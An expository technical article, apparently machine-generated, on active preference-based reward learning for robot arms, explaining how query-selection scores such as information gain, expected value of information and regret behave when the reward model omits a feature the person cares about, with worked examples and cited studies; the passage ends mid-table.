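# Choosing Reward Questions When the Reward Model Lacks a Feature That Matters

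## How a learner decides which preference question to ask

Preference-based reward learning is a family of methods for finding out what a person wants a machine to do. The person compares examples of behavior, and a program uses the choices to infer a reward function, which gives every behavior a number that is higher the more the person likes it. The machine then carries out the behavior with the highest number. Roboticists use these methods because a good reward function is hard to write by hand, and because pointing at the better of two motions takes less physical effort than guiding a robot arm through a whole motion. But one choice between two options carries at most one bit of information, as Bıyık, Losey and colleagues note in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020).

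A program that asks at random therefore needs many answers. Active learning reduces that number. Before each question, the program scores a set of candidates and asks the person the one with the highest score. The scores depend on a list of reward features, which are measurable aspects of behavior that the person might care about. Someone has to supply this list in advance, and it may lack a feature that matters to the person. The details of the scoring rules explain why scoring does not correct this omission.

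### The reward as a weighted sum

*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) uses a scene in which a robot arm carries a cup of coffee across a table with a laptop on it, both in simulation and in a study with twelve people. The scene is described by four features: horizontal distance from the laptop, height above the table, horizontal distance from a person nearby, and how upright the cup is. The participants had to teach the arm to keep the cup upright, low over the table, and away from the laptop and the person.

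A trajectory, written $\xi$, is one complete motion of the arm, recorded as a sequence of states. A policy is a rule that picks an action for every state. Without chance events, a policy and a starting position determine the trajectory, so choosing a policy here means choosing a route for the cup.

Most work in this field assumes a linear reward. Let $\phi_i(s)$ be the value of feature $i$ in state $s$, and let $\Phi_i(\xi)$ be the sum of those values along the trajectory. The reward of the trajectory is then

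$$R_w(\xi) = \sum_i w_i\,\Phi_i(\xi), \qquad \Phi_i(\xi) = \sum_{s \in \xi} \phi_i(s).$$

The weights $w_i$ determine how much each feature counts and in which direction. A positive weight on laptop distance rewards routes that stay far from the laptop, and a negative weight on height rewards routes that stay low. Bıyık and colleagues limit the length of the weight vector to one. This doesn't restrict which rankings the weights can express, because multiplying every weight by the same positive number doesn't change how routes are ranked. The features are given in advance, so the program has to learn only the weights. Its hypothesis space, the set of reward functions it considers possible, is therefore every allowed weighting of the listed features.

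### Noisy answers and the belief about the weights

People do not answer perfectly. They misjudge distances or lose interest, and sometimes two routes look about equally good. The usual model of this is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. It gives the probability that a person with weights $w$ picks route A over route B as

$$P(A \mid w) = \frac{e^{\beta R_w(A)}}{e^{\beta R_w(A)} + e^{\beta R_w(B)}}.$$

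Roboticists often call such a person "Boltzmann-rational". The number $\beta$ is the rationality coefficient. When $\beta$ is zero, the person chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows, the person picks the higher-reward route more reliably. If A is better than B by one unit of reward, the person picks A with probability 0.73 when $\beta = 1$ and 0.95 when $\beta = 3$. Designers usually fix $\beta$ in advance, but a program can also estimate it from the person's input.

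The program keeps a belief $b(w)$, a probability distribution over weightings. After the person gives answer $q$ to question $Q$, Bayes' rule revises it:

$$b_{\text{new}}(w) \propto P(q \mid Q, w)\, b(w).$$

For example, suppose route A stays far from the laptop but lifts the cup high, while route B keeps the cup low but passes close to the laptop. Only two weightings remain plausible, each with probability 0.50. The first puts most weight on avoiding the laptop, so A earns 1 and B earns 0. The second puts most weight on staying low, so A earns 0 and B earns 1. If the person picks A, the probability of the first weighting rises to 0.73 with $\beta = 1$, or to 0.95 with $\beta = 3$. In realistic cases the belief has no simple formula, so the program represents it with a few hundred or thousand sampled weight vectors.

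### Scores for what an answer reveals

Ideally the program would plan a whole sequence of questions, each depending on the earlier answers. That problem is NP-hard, so the methods in use are greedy, meaning they look one question ahead.

Volume removal was an early standard. Write $p(q)$ for the probability of answer $q$, averaged over the current belief. Multiplying the belief by the likelihood of an answer, without rescaling it afterwards, shrinks its total from 1 to $p(q)$. The expected loss is the score:

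$$\text{VR}(Q) = \sum_q p(q)\,\bigl(1 - p(q)\bigr) = 1 - \sum_q p(q)^2.$$

With two options, the volume removal score is largest, at one half, when both answers are equally likely. Bıyık and colleagues showed that a useless question can get this top score. If the program shows the same route twice, each answer has probability one half under every weighting, so the question scores one half even though the program learns nothing from the answer. The useful question from the example, A against B, also scores one half, so volume removal ranks the two questions equally.

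Information gain repairs this. It is the expected drop in the entropy $H$ of the belief, entropy being the standard measure of uncertainty in bits:

$$\text{IG}(Q) = H(w) - \mathbb{E}_q\bigl[H(w \mid q)\bigr] = H(q) - \mathbb{E}_w\bigl[H(q \mid w)\bigr].$$

The second form explains the improvement. Its first term is the program's uncertainty about the answer, and its second is the uncertainty that would remain even if the weights were known, because the person might hesitate. Two identical routes score $1 - 1 = 0$. The A-or-B question scores 0.16 bits with $\beta = 1$ and 0.72 bits with $\beta = 3$. Questions therefore score high when the program cannot predict the answer but the person can answer easily. The criterion is still widely used, and *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) applies it to neural network reward models.

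### Scores for what an answer changes

Information gain counts every bit about the weights equally, whether or not it affects what the arm will do. Suppose the learner is unsure only whether the person cares a little or a lot about keeping the cup upright, and the arm can hold the cup level on any route without giving up anything else the person wants. The best route is then the same under both weightings. A question comparing a slightly tilted cup far from the laptop with a level cup close to it would have positive information gain, because the answer would help separate the two weightings, but it would not change the arm's behavior.

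Decision-relevant query selection scores the change in behavior instead. The classic form is the expected value of information, or EVOI, which comes from decision analysis. Vendrov, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation*, state it for recommender systems. With routes in place of products, and with $b_q$ for the belief after answer $q$, it reads

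$$\text{EVOI}(Q) = \sum_q p(q)\,\max_\xi \mathbb{E}_{w \sim b_q}\bigl[R_w(\xi)\bigr] \;-\; \max_\xi \mathbb{E}_{w \sim b}\bigl[R_w(\xi)\bigr].$$

The last term is the expected reward of the best route on present knowledge. The sum is the expected reward of the best route after the answer is known. For the A-or-B question with $\beta = 1$, the arm's expected reward is 0.50 before asking and 0.73 after, so the question is worth 0.23 units of reward. The upright-cup question is worth exactly zero because the same route stays best after either answer and the revised beliefs, averaged over the answers, equal the original belief.

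Because EVOI is measured in reward, it also gives a natural point to stop asking. Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences*, had a robot arm move a cup to a spot that only the person knew. At each step, the program scored several pairs of possible actions and asked the person a question only if the best score passed a threshold. The calculation assumes that no further question will follow, as Myers and colleagues acknowledge, so a question that is useful only together with a second one can score zero.

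A different route to the same end goes through regret, the reward lost by following the chosen policy instead of the best one. Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020), in *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, look for two plausible weightings that would make each other's best routes look as bad as possible. They define regret as a ratio of costs. Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, restate the criterion in terms of reward. Let $\xi_u$ be the best route under a weighting $u$, and $\xi_v$ the best route under a weighting $v$. If $u$ is right and the arm follows $v$, the loss is $L(u,v) = R_u(\xi_u) - R_u(\xi_v)$. The program picks the pair of weightings that maximizes

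$$b(u)\,b(v)\,\bigl[L(u,v) + L(v,u)\bigr]$$

and asks the person to compare $\xi_u$ with $\xi_v$. The second loss in the bracket covers the opposite case, in which $v$ is right and the arm follows $u$. If both weightings have the same best route, the bracket is zero however far apart the weights lie. EVOI averages over the belief, whereas this rule goes after the single costliest confusion that is still reasonably likely. It has a practical drawback, which Ellis and colleagues point out: the program must be able to find the best route for any weighting it considers.

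### How many questions this saves

*Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a robot that collects food for a person in a small grid and has time for only four moves. The grid contains a cherry, a pear, an apple and some corn, and the robot can ask for a rating of any item. Only two policies could turn out to be best. Both pick up the cherry and neither reaches the pear, so ratings of those two items would improve the reward model but could not help the robot choose between the policies. The robot can identify the best policy by asking only about the apple and the corn, which takes two questions instead of four.

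Wilde and colleagues tested the regret rule against information gain with simulated users. On a driving task with four features, the two rules did about equally well by the end, though the regret rule found good paths sooner. The gap was much wider on a task in which a mobile robot had to learn 19 weights, most of them for areas that a user wanted it to seek out or avoid. Nearly every run with the regret rule reached the best path after five questions, while the average path with information gain was still about 15 percent worse than the best one after eight. The learned weights were equally poor under both rules, so the robot can take the right path even when its weights are quite wrong.

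These savings may not carry over to other tasks. If the laptop is always far from every sensible route, a learner using a decision-relevant score will remain uncertain about the laptop's weight, which will matter if someone moves the laptop. Ellis and colleagues stress this problem for rewards learned in one setting, such as a simulator, and used in another, such as on a real robot. In the mobile-robot task of Wilde and colleagues, success on one pair of start and goal points did not predict success on another, because each feature concerned only one part of the map.

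*PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) adds guarantees to the regret-focused approach. Its criterion, PAC-EIG, applies the same logic to demonstrations instead of comparisons, selecting the starting states from which an expert should demonstrate the task. For every state and alternative action, the program classes the current policy's choice as correct, nearly correct or wrong according to how much reward it gives up. It then requests the demonstration with the highest information gain about those classes. Bajgar and colleagues prove an upper bound on the expected number of demonstrations needed before the policy's regret is, with high probability, below a chosen limit.

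Their experiments also show when focusing on regret helps. In a ten-by-ten grid with only two possible starting points, a version that weights each state by how often the policy visits it reached zero regret within 50 queries, ahead of a criterion that selects queries for information about the reward itself. The unweighted version did no better than the information criterion. In a smaller grid where the task could start anywhere, the two approaches did about equally well, presumably because few states were safe to ignore.

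### What every score takes for granted

All of these scores are computed over weightings in the learner's belief, which covers only the hypothesis space. Bayes' rule moves probability from one weighting to another but never outside that space. The probability in the guarantee of Bajgar and colleagues is also calculated from the learner's belief about the reward. The scores and the guarantee therefore rely on the assumption that the person's true reward lies somewhere in the hypothesis space. When it does not, the hypothesis space is misspecified. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) points out that even methods that track their uncertainty consider only which hypothesis is right, not whether any of them is.

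Researchers make this assumption knowingly. Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh (2021), whose software library *APReL* collects many of these criteria, describe the linear reward over known features as a common way to keep the Bayesian calculation tractable. Wilde and colleagues note that a user might consider features the model lacks, and they allow for this by giving every answer a fixed probability of being wrong, which treats the omission as noise.

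An underspecified feature is easy to confuse with a missing one. Suppose laptop distance is on the learner's list of features, but the person paid little attention to it in their demonstrations. The feature is then underspecified, because it has a weight but the data haven't settled what that weight should be. For this case, Merker and colleagues detect which features the demonstrations taught poorly and flatten the learner's belief over those weights, while keeping what the demonstrations taught about the others. Information gain then favors pairs of routes that differ in laptop distance, because the learner is uncertain about its weight. Over 20 simulated configurations, this improved the reward of the learned behavior by 13 percent after five questions, compared with ordinary active learning.

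If laptop distance is removed from the list, only height, distance from the person and uprightness remain. The person still wants the coffee kept away from the laptop, but no weighting of those three features can represent that preference in general. Laptop distance now has no weight, so a score cannot measure uncertainty about how much it matters. The method of Merker and colleagues does not cover this case because it takes the set of candidate features as given.

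## Why a missing feature is never asked about

Once laptop distance is off the list, the person's true reward has a part that the program can represent and a part that it cannot:

$$R^*(\xi) = \sum_i w^*_i\,\Phi_i(\xi) \;+\; w_m\,\Phi_m(\xi).$$

The sum runs over the listed features. $\Phi_m$ is the missing feature, here how far the route stays from the laptop, and $w_m$ is the weight the person gives it. A person who compares two routes responds to both the listed features and the missing one. The program's model of that person contains only the sum, and the program uses this model to compute every score.

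### What a score can depend on

Write $\Delta\Phi_i = \Phi_i(A) - \Phi_i(B)$ for the difference between routes A and B in listed feature $i$. The Bradley-Terry formula then becomes

$$P(A \mid w) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta \sum_i w_i\,\Delta\Phi_i}}.$$

The laptop term does not appear, because no weighting in the hypothesis space has a place for it. From these probabilities and its current belief, the program works out how likely each answer is and what it would believe afterwards. Information gain uses nothing else. The expected value of information also needs the reward of the best route before and after the answer, but the program calculates that reward with the same weightings. In the regret rule, the two losses add up to

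$$L(u,v) + L(v,u) = \sum_i (u_i - v_i)\,\bigl[\Phi_i(\xi_u) - \Phi_i(\xi_v)\bigr],$$

which again contains only listed features. The ratio that Wilde and colleagues use depends on the routes' total costs as well as on the differences between them, but those costs also come from the listed features.

Two questions with the same listed-feature differences therefore get the same score, however much their routes differ in laptop distance. A question scores zero if every weighting that still has nonzero probability gives answer A the same probability $p$. The program's uncertainty about the answer is then the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability $p$, and knowing the weights would not reduce it, so the information gain is zero. Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of every weighting by the same number, which leaves the belief and the best route unchanged, so the value of information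 is also zero.

The clearest case is a pair of routes that differ only in their distance from the laptop, which is not a listed feature. *Asking Easy Questions* (2019) recommends information gain because it favors easy questions, and the person could immediately choose between a route over the laptop and one well clear of it. But information gain is calculated from a model of the person that includes only height, uprightness and distance from people. The two routes are equal on all three, so the model provides no basis for choosing between them, and the pair scores zero, just as two identical routes do.

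Volume removal gives its top score to a pair of routes that differ only in laptop distance, as it does to identical routes. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) shows that volume removal can produce pairs of trajectories that are almost indistinguishable, so a program using it might happen to show the person such a pair. The program would learn nothing from the answer, because every weighting gives both answers a probability of one half.

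Merker and colleagues use the same property on purpose. They give each feature its own rationality coefficient in each question and set it to zero for features they want the person to ignore. A zero removes the feature from the predicted answer, so a question whose routes differ only in such features produces no information. A missing feature in effect has a coefficient of zero in every question, but nobody has asked the person to ignore it.

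The argument also applies when the reward is not a weighted sum and the questions do not compare routes. *Active Reward Learning for Co-Robotic Vision Based Exploration in Bandwidth Limited Environments* (Jamieson, How and Girdhar, 2020) describes a robot that explores remote places such as the deep sea and can send only a few of its images to a human operator, who labels each one as interesting or not. The program reduces every image to a short numerical description of its contents. It then scores the image by estimating how much reward the robot would gain by changing its path in response to the label, so an image whose label would not change the path scores zero. In some simulations with limited bandwidth, this rule collected up to 17 percent more reward than the next-best one. But the score depends only on the description, so two images with the same description get the same score, even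 if a biologist would find only one of them interesting. Jamieson and colleagues therefore require that descriptions be similar if and only if people perceive the images as similar.

### Three routes past a laptop

A small example shows how far computed regret can fall below true regret. The arm has three possible routes. The program's list of features includes speed and closeness to the table but not laptop clearance. The program assumes that its two weights are nonnegative and sum to 1, so the weight on speed, $s$, fully describes any hypothesis. The person's true weights are 0.5 on speed, 0.5 on closeness to the table and 1 on clearance.

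| Route | Speed | Closeness to table | Laptop clearance (missing) | Reward in the program's model | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0 | $0.2 + 0.8s$ | 0.6 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0 | $0.8 - 0.2s$ | 0.7 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1 | $0.7 - 0.2s$ | 1.6 |

Route B beats route C by 0.1 on each listed feature, so it has 0.1 more reward under every hypothesis. The question "B or C?" therefore scores zero, although it is the comparison that would most directly show the person's preference for clearance. The score is still zero when the answers are noisy. With $\beta = 1$, the program predicts that the person will pick B with probability 0.525 under every weighting, so its belief would stay the same however often the person picked C. A person with the true weights would pick C about 71 percent of the time.

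Suppose the person answers without error and the program starts with all values of $s$ equally likely. The program plans to take route B, whose expected reward is 0.7, compared with 0.6 for each of the others. Route A would be better than B if $s$ were above 0.6, so it is worth asking about those two. The regret rule picks the extreme weightings, $s = 0$ and $s = 1$. Taking A when $s = 0$ would lose 0.6, and taking B when $s = 1$ would lose 0.4. The program asks "A or B?" and the person chooses B.

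This answer rules out every value of $s$ above 0.6. Route B is the best route under all the hypotheses that remain, so the program computes a maximum regret of zero and stops asking. The true regret is $1.6 - 0.7 = 0.9$, the same as before the question. It splits into the two parts of the true reward:

$$R^*(C) - R^*(B) = \underbrace{-0.1}_{\text{listed features}} + \underbrace{1.0}_{\text{clearance}} = 0.9.$$

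The program can calculate only the listed part, which favors B. If the person's weight on clearance were 5 instead of 1, the true regret would be 4.9 and the computed regret would still be zero. A computed regret of zero therefore puts no upper limit on the true regret.

The method of Lindner and colleagues would reach the same result by a different calculation. It samples reward functions from the current belief, finds a good policy for each, and chooses questions that help distinguish these candidates. Once no uncertainty remains about the differences in their returns, the program can identify the best policy, if the candidates include an optimal one. Route C is not the best route for any value of $s$, so it would never become a candidate.

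### Keeping a wider prior

A wider starting belief, or prior, would lead the arm to the right route in the example, but for the wrong reason. If the designer allowed negative weights, the question "B or C?" would have a positive score, because C beats B whenever the two weights add up to less than zero. After the answers "B over A" and "C over B", the arm would correctly take route C. But the only weightings that fit both answers put a negative weight on speed, so the program would infer that the person dislikes fast motion, and the arm would keep moving slowly after someone had taken the laptop away.

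Widening the prior has no effect when routes match on every listed feature. The differences between their features are all zero, and zero times any weight is still zero, so every added hypothesis predicts even odds. The flat prior of Merker and colleagues doesn't help here because it applies only to listed features.

Assuming that answers are less reliable does not help either. Wilde and colleagues set the probability of a correct answer to 0.85 in their simulations. Then the answer "B over A" would raise the probability that B is better than A from 0.60 to 0.89, and three such answers would raise it above 0.99. The program might repeat the question "A or B?" a few times before stopping. But "B or C?" would still score zero, since the answer "B" would have a probability of 0.85 under every hypothesis.

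A longer list of features would help, but in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022) consider it impossible, for most real-world tasks, to specify in advance every feature that might matter.

### Questions that vary the missing feature by accident

The derivation covers only what a program asks about on purpose. Routes that differ in speed and height usually differ in other ways too, so a question chosen for its listed features may also vary laptop clearance. For example, with the three routes above and error-free answers, "A or C?" has an information gain of 1.00 bit, because its answer would split the range of $s$ exactly in half, while "A or B?" has 0.97 bits. A program using information gain would therefore ask "A or C?" first, without considering the laptop. (The expected value of information is higher for "A or B?", at 0.080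 compared with 0.075.) The person would choose C, mainly because of the laptop, but the program would take this as evidence that closeness to the table matters more than speed. It would then settle on route B and again compute a maximum regret of zero.

Answers can contain evidence about a missing feature even when the questions weren't chosen to find it. Katz, Maleki and colleagues (2021), in *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, asked 15 licensed drivers to compare simulated car trajectories. Their program chose 100 questions for each driver using four hand-coded features: staying in the lane, keeping speed, heading and avoiding collisions. They then trained a small neural network on the answers to serve as a fifth feature. On 75 further comparisons, the extra feature improved predictions for 14 of the 15 drivers, by 2 to 21 percent. Some of this gain may come from refining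 the four original features, since the network's inputs were lane position, heading, speed and distance to the other car.

One participant's results are stronger evidence. The hand-coded collision feature has the same value whether the car is ahead of the other car or the same distance behind it. When Katz and colleagues gave the network an additional input indicating whether the lengthwise gap between the cars was growing or shrinking, it learned that this participant preferred to be in front. The program had not chosen any question to find this out, but its questions had varied the car's position anyway, and the answers reflected the preference. The additional input did not have the same effect for every participant.

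How often such accidents happen should depend on how the program selects its questions. Random selection varies the missing feature about as often as it varies among the available routes. Regret-based selection may do so less often, because Wilde and colleagues' method presents only paths that are optimal under some weighting. Route C gives up a little of each listed feature for a large gain in the missing one, so it is not optimal under any hypothesis. Two of the three possible questions in the example include C, so random selection would ask about it two times in three. The regret rule would never ask about it.

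Published experiments differ in the same way in their candidate questions. In Wilde and colleagues' driving tests, the regret rule chose among optimal paths for 200 weightings, while information gain chose among 500,000 pairs of random paths. Restricting information gain to optimal paths did not change the results, but the simulated users in those tests cared only about listed features.

It is therefore an inference that regret-based selection misses more. No published experiment appears to have removed a feature and counted how often each rule's questions happened to vary it. The driving study by Katz and colleagues is a reason for caution, because its questions also showed only trajectories optimized for sampled weightings, yet an unlisted preference still appeared in the answers.

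The closest test is in Mehta and Losey's *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022). They had 500 simulated people teach a robot arm through one demonstration and ten comparisons, in a scene with three relevant features (distance from a bowl, distance from a ball, and height above the table). One learner used the feature-based method of Bıyık and colleagues, which actively chooses its own questions. When Mehta and Losey removed one of the three features, this learner's regret rose as it received more answers. They did not run it with random questions, so we can't tell from their results how much of the harm came from the choice of questions and how much from misreading the answers. They compared active with random questions only for a neural network learner with no feature list, and its regret was lower with active questions.

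### Learning from the raw state instead

That neural learner takes another approach to the problem by doing without the feature list. A network can calculate the reward from the raw state, meaning the recorded positions of the robot's joints and the objects around it. Laptop distance is a function of those positions, so the network can represent it, and a program can then deliberately choose questions about it. Mehta and Losey train three networks on the same input from the person and look for pairs of routes that the networks rank differently, each with confidence. If one network rewards distance from the laptop and another doesn't, a question that varies this distance can score well. If all three give the laptop no importance, which is possible because they share training data, the question again has little or no value.

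In the bowl-and-ball experiment, the networks ended with lower regret than the feature-based learner when that learner lacked a feature, but did worse when it had all three. Mehta and Losey found much the same when simulated people gave demonstrations and corrections instead of comparisons. Their networks did no better than two feature-based methods that had every feature, and did worse than both on the task of keeping a cup upright. When those methods lacked one feature, the networks had lower regret than both on the cup task and on a task of avoiding a laptop.

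The drawback is that a flexible network can fit the same data in many ways. In an example from Bobu and colleagues, a person gives a single demonstration of moving a cup around a laptop. A network could explain the motion by a wish to avoid the laptop, but also by a wish to keep the cup upright or a preference for curved paths. To rule out the wrong explanations, the person has to supply many demonstrations that differ in the right ways. Bobu and colleagues trained a network on a raw state of 27 numbers plus the features the robot already had, and they chose the demonstrations to be as informative as possible. With up to ten demonstrations, the network learned roughly where the laptop was but not how to weigh distance from it against the other features, and its error did not fall steadily as they added demonstrations. They also had to train on positions and orientations separately, because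 accidental correlations between the two made joint training difficult.

These results look less favorable to raw-state learning than those of Mehta and Losey, partly because the tests differed. Mehta and Losey measured the regret of the arm's learned route for the task. Bobu and colleagues compared the learned reward with the true one at 10,000 positions across the arm's reach, many of them far from any demonstration. A network can learn a good route from a few inputs without learning a reward that still holds when the arm starts elsewhere or the laptop is in a new place.

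Learning from comparisons alone can take far more answers than a person would want to give. Lindner and colleagues used 1,400 simulated comparisons per task to train neural reward models for standard locomotion problems, in which simulated bodies learn to run, hop or swim. Their method of choosing questions beat random selection on average but did worse in a few environments, so active selection is also less dependable in this setting.

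A raw state is also a list of measurements, and it can be incomplete too. If the robot doesn't record how full the cup is, carrying a full cup and carrying a nearly empty one along the same path produce identical inputs. Every network gives them the same reward, so a question comparing them scores zero for the same reason as before. The network of Katz and colleagues had this limitation at first because it received only the distance between the two cars. It gave the same value to being ahead and being behind, and further training on the same inputs could not have separated the two.

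## What the missing feature does to the answers

When a question happens to vary laptop clearance, the person's answer reflects it, but the program has to explain the answer using only the features on its list. In the example of the three routes past the laptop, the true weights are now 0.7 on speed, 0.3 on closeness to the table and 1 on clearance. As before, the program's model puts weight $s$ on speed and $1 - s$ on closeness to the table.

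| Route | Reward in the program's model | True reward without clearance | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $0.2 + 0.8s$ | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| B | $0.8 - 0.2s$ | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| C | $0.7 - 0.2s$ | 0.56 | 1.56 |

### One answer misread

Suppose earlier answers have left two hypotheses. The first, $s = 0.7$, is correct for the listed features and has probability 0.75. The second, $s = 0.4$, has probability 0.25. The program plans to take route A, whose expected reward is 0.70, compared with 0.675 for route B. If people answer without error, the answer to either "A or B?" or "A or C?" would distinguish the two hypotheses. The questions therefore have the same information gain and the same expected value of information, 0.05.

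If the program asks "A or B?", the person picks A and the program correctly keeps $s = 0.7$. If it asks "A or C?", the person picks C because of the laptop. In the program's model, C beats A only when $s$ is below 0.5, so the program discards the correct weight, keeps $s = 0.4$ and switches to route B. The true reward falls by 0.10, from 0.76 to 0.66, although the program had calculated an expected gain of 0.05 from the question. It doesn't take route C, which the person has just chosen, because B beats C under every weighting in its model.

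Asking a question can make the program's plan worse on average when its model of the person leaves out the reason for the answer, because the program can then misinterpret the answer. Calculated within that model, the expected value of information is never negative, since the program can always ignore an answer and keep its old plan.

### Certain and wrong

People's answers are noisy, so one might hope that a longer series of questions would correct the mistake. Whether it does depends on how Bayes' rule behaves when no hypothesis is right. Let $p^*_Q$ be the true probability that the person gives the first answer to question $Q$, and $p_Q(w)$ the probability that weighting $w$ predicts. The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how badly the prediction fits:

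$$D_Q(w) = p^*_Q \log\frac{p^*_Q}{p_Q(w)} + (1 - p^*_Q)\log\frac{1 - p^*_Q}{1 - p_Q(w)}.$$

It is zero when the prediction is exact and positive otherwise. If question $Q$ makes up a share $\alpha_Q$ of all questions, the overall misfit of a weighting is $D(w) = \sum_Q \alpha_Q D_Q(w)$. Each answer multiplies the odds between two weightings by the ratio of their predictions. After $n$ answers, starting from equal odds, the law of large numbers gives

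$$\frac{1}{n}\log\frac{b_n(w)}{b_n(v)} \;\to\; D(v) - D(w).$$

The odds in favor of the better-fitting weighting therefore grow exponentially, even if both fit badly.

Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that as data accumulate, the belief concentrates on a set that depends on the model, the range of the prior and the actual distribution of the observations. This set contains only the true value if the model is correct, but it can contain several points if the model is wrong, and Berk gives an example in which the belief never settles on any one of them. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, extended the analysis to much larger hypothesis spaces and showed that the belief concentrates near the hypotheses with the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence from the truth.

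Suppose the program keeps asking "A or C?" with $\beta = 1$, and the person picks C 69 percent of the time. The program's model can match that rate only with $s = -0.3$, which the prior rules out. The nearest allowed value, $s = 0$, predicts 62 percent, while the correct value, $s = 0.7$, predicts only 45 percent. After 100 answers, the odds for $s = 0$ over $s = 0.7$ are typically above 40,000 to 1. By then the program assigns a probability near 1 to the person not caring about speed, even though speed has the larger of the two listed weights.

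More answers reduce only the error that comes from having too few of them. Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, prove an error bound with this structure for a related problem, in which the learner must estimate its features with an imperfect model of the world. One term of the bound goes to zero as the number of comparisons grows, but another depends on the accuracy of that model, and more comparisons don't reduce it.

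### The questions influence which wrong answer wins

The shares $\alpha_Q$ in the misfit formula come from the program's own choices. Two programs with the same features, the same prior and the same person can therefore become certain of different things:

| Questions asked | Speed weight the belief settles on | Route taken | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only "A or B?" | 0.70 | A | 0.76 |
| All three pairs equally often | 0.22 | B | 0.66 |
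| Only "A or C?" | 0 | B | 0.66 |

The first program gets the speed weight right because A and B have the same clearance. But if the program asks only "A or B?" and "A or C?", and more than about one in ten of its questions is "A or C?", the belief settles below 0.6 and the arm takes route B.

Choosing questions by information gain can leave a program with a worse estimate of $s$ than choosing them at random. If the program starts with all values of $s$ equally likely, it asks "A or C?" first. Most answers favor C, so its belief moves toward zero. The answer to "A or C?" is still harder to predict than the answer to "A or B?", so the program asks it again and usually ends at $s = 0$, although the correct value is 0.7. A program that started out fairly sure that $s$ was above 0.6 would ask "A or B?" instead and could settle on 0.7.

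Economists have studied this feedback in agents whose beliefs guide their actions and whose actions determine what they observe. Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models*, show that the key to predicting such an agent's behavior is how often it has taken each action. *Dynamics and Contracts for an Agent with Misspecified Beliefs* (2024) proves that, under certain conditions, an agent with two actions always settles into a Berk-Nash equilibrium, where its beliefs fit the data from its own actions as well as any hypothesis its model allows, and its actions are the best ones given those beliefs. The agent then sees nothing that would make it change its actions, even though its model is wrong. These theorems cover agents that maximize immediate reward, so they apply to question selection only by analogy.

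### How a listed feature absorbs the missing weight

Econometricians know the underlying mechanism as omitted-variable bias. Write the difference in the missing feature between two routes as the part that the listed features predict plus a remainder:

$$\Delta\Phi_m = \sum_i \delta_i\,\Delta\Phi_i + r.$$

The coefficients $\delta_i$ describe how the missing feature moves with the listed ones across the questions asked. Substituting this into the true reward gives

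$$\Delta R^* = \sum_i \bigl(w^*_i + w_m\delta_i\bigr)\,\Delta\Phi_i + w_m r.$$

A program given only the listed features will learn $w^*_i + w_m\delta_i$ instead of $w^*_i$. In "A or C?", moving from C to A raises speed by 0.5 and lowers clearance by 1. Because the two listed weights must sum to 1, the whole preference for clearance is subtracted from the speed weight, which gives $0.7 - 1 = -0.3$, the value found above.

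If the remainder $r$ is zero, the wrong weights predict every answer as well as the true reward does. Suppose every detour around the laptop loses as much speed as it gains in clearance. If the program allows negative weights, it will learn a speed weight of $0.7 - 1 = -0.3$. This works well at that table, where the slow routes are the safe ones. If someone then moves the laptop so that the fast routes have the most clearance, one unit of speed becomes worth $0.7 + 1 = 1.7$ to the person, but the learned weight still favors slow routes, which now pass close to the laptop. Pushing a robot's arm to correct it can shift the weights in the same way.

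If the missing feature is unrelated to the listed ones across the questions, all the $\delta_i$ are zero and the preference for clearance looks like extra noise. In ordinary linear regression, the listed weights are then correct on average. In the Bradley-Terry model they tend to shrink toward zero, but by similar proportions, so the ranking of routes by listed features mostly stays the same. The damage therefore comes from correlation between the missing feature and the listed ones, and the choice of questions affects how strong that correlation is.

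A learned reward can rely on a correlated feature even when the true cause is available to the program. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) describe a program that learns to drive by watching a person. The brake indicator on the dashboard lights up whenever the driver brakes, so the program may learn to reward braking when the light is on, although drivers don't brake because of the light. They also trained neural networks to predict the reward in Atari video games. In Seaquest, the network relied most consistently on the score display, and its predictions became much noisier when they removed it.

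Behavior suffered less than the predictions did. A policy trained on the noisy Seaquest reward still scored about as well as one trained on the true reward. Michaud and colleagues found something similar in a small grid, where a network had learned to give a reward whenever no goal block was visible. Adding a second goal block disrupted the network's outputs, but policies trained on them still reached a goal. So a broken correlation always makes the learned reward wrong, but it changes behavior only if a different route then scores highest under that reward.

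### When active questions do worse than random ones

Statisticians have studied the same problem in regression, where a program chooses the inputs at which to measure an unknown function. The standard method chooses inputs that keep the random error of the estimate small. It assumes the model is correct, so it ignores systematic error. *Active Learning for Misspecified Models* (Sugiyama, 2005), an early analysis, showed that this is safe only if the part of the function missing from the model is very small. The limit tightens as the data grow, because more measurements reduce random error but not systematic error.

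One of Sugiyama's tests amounts to a missing feature. The true function was $1 - x + x^2 + \delta x^3$, and the model contained a constant, $x$ and $x^2$ but no $x^3$. Each method took 100 measurements, and Sugiyama averaged the prediction error over 100 runs:

| Size of the missing term ($\delta$) | Random inputs | Standard active selection | Weighted active selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.60 | 1.34 | 1.99 |
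| 0.04 | 2.62 | 3.27 | 2.02 |
| 0.5 | 6.87 | 303 | 5.94 |

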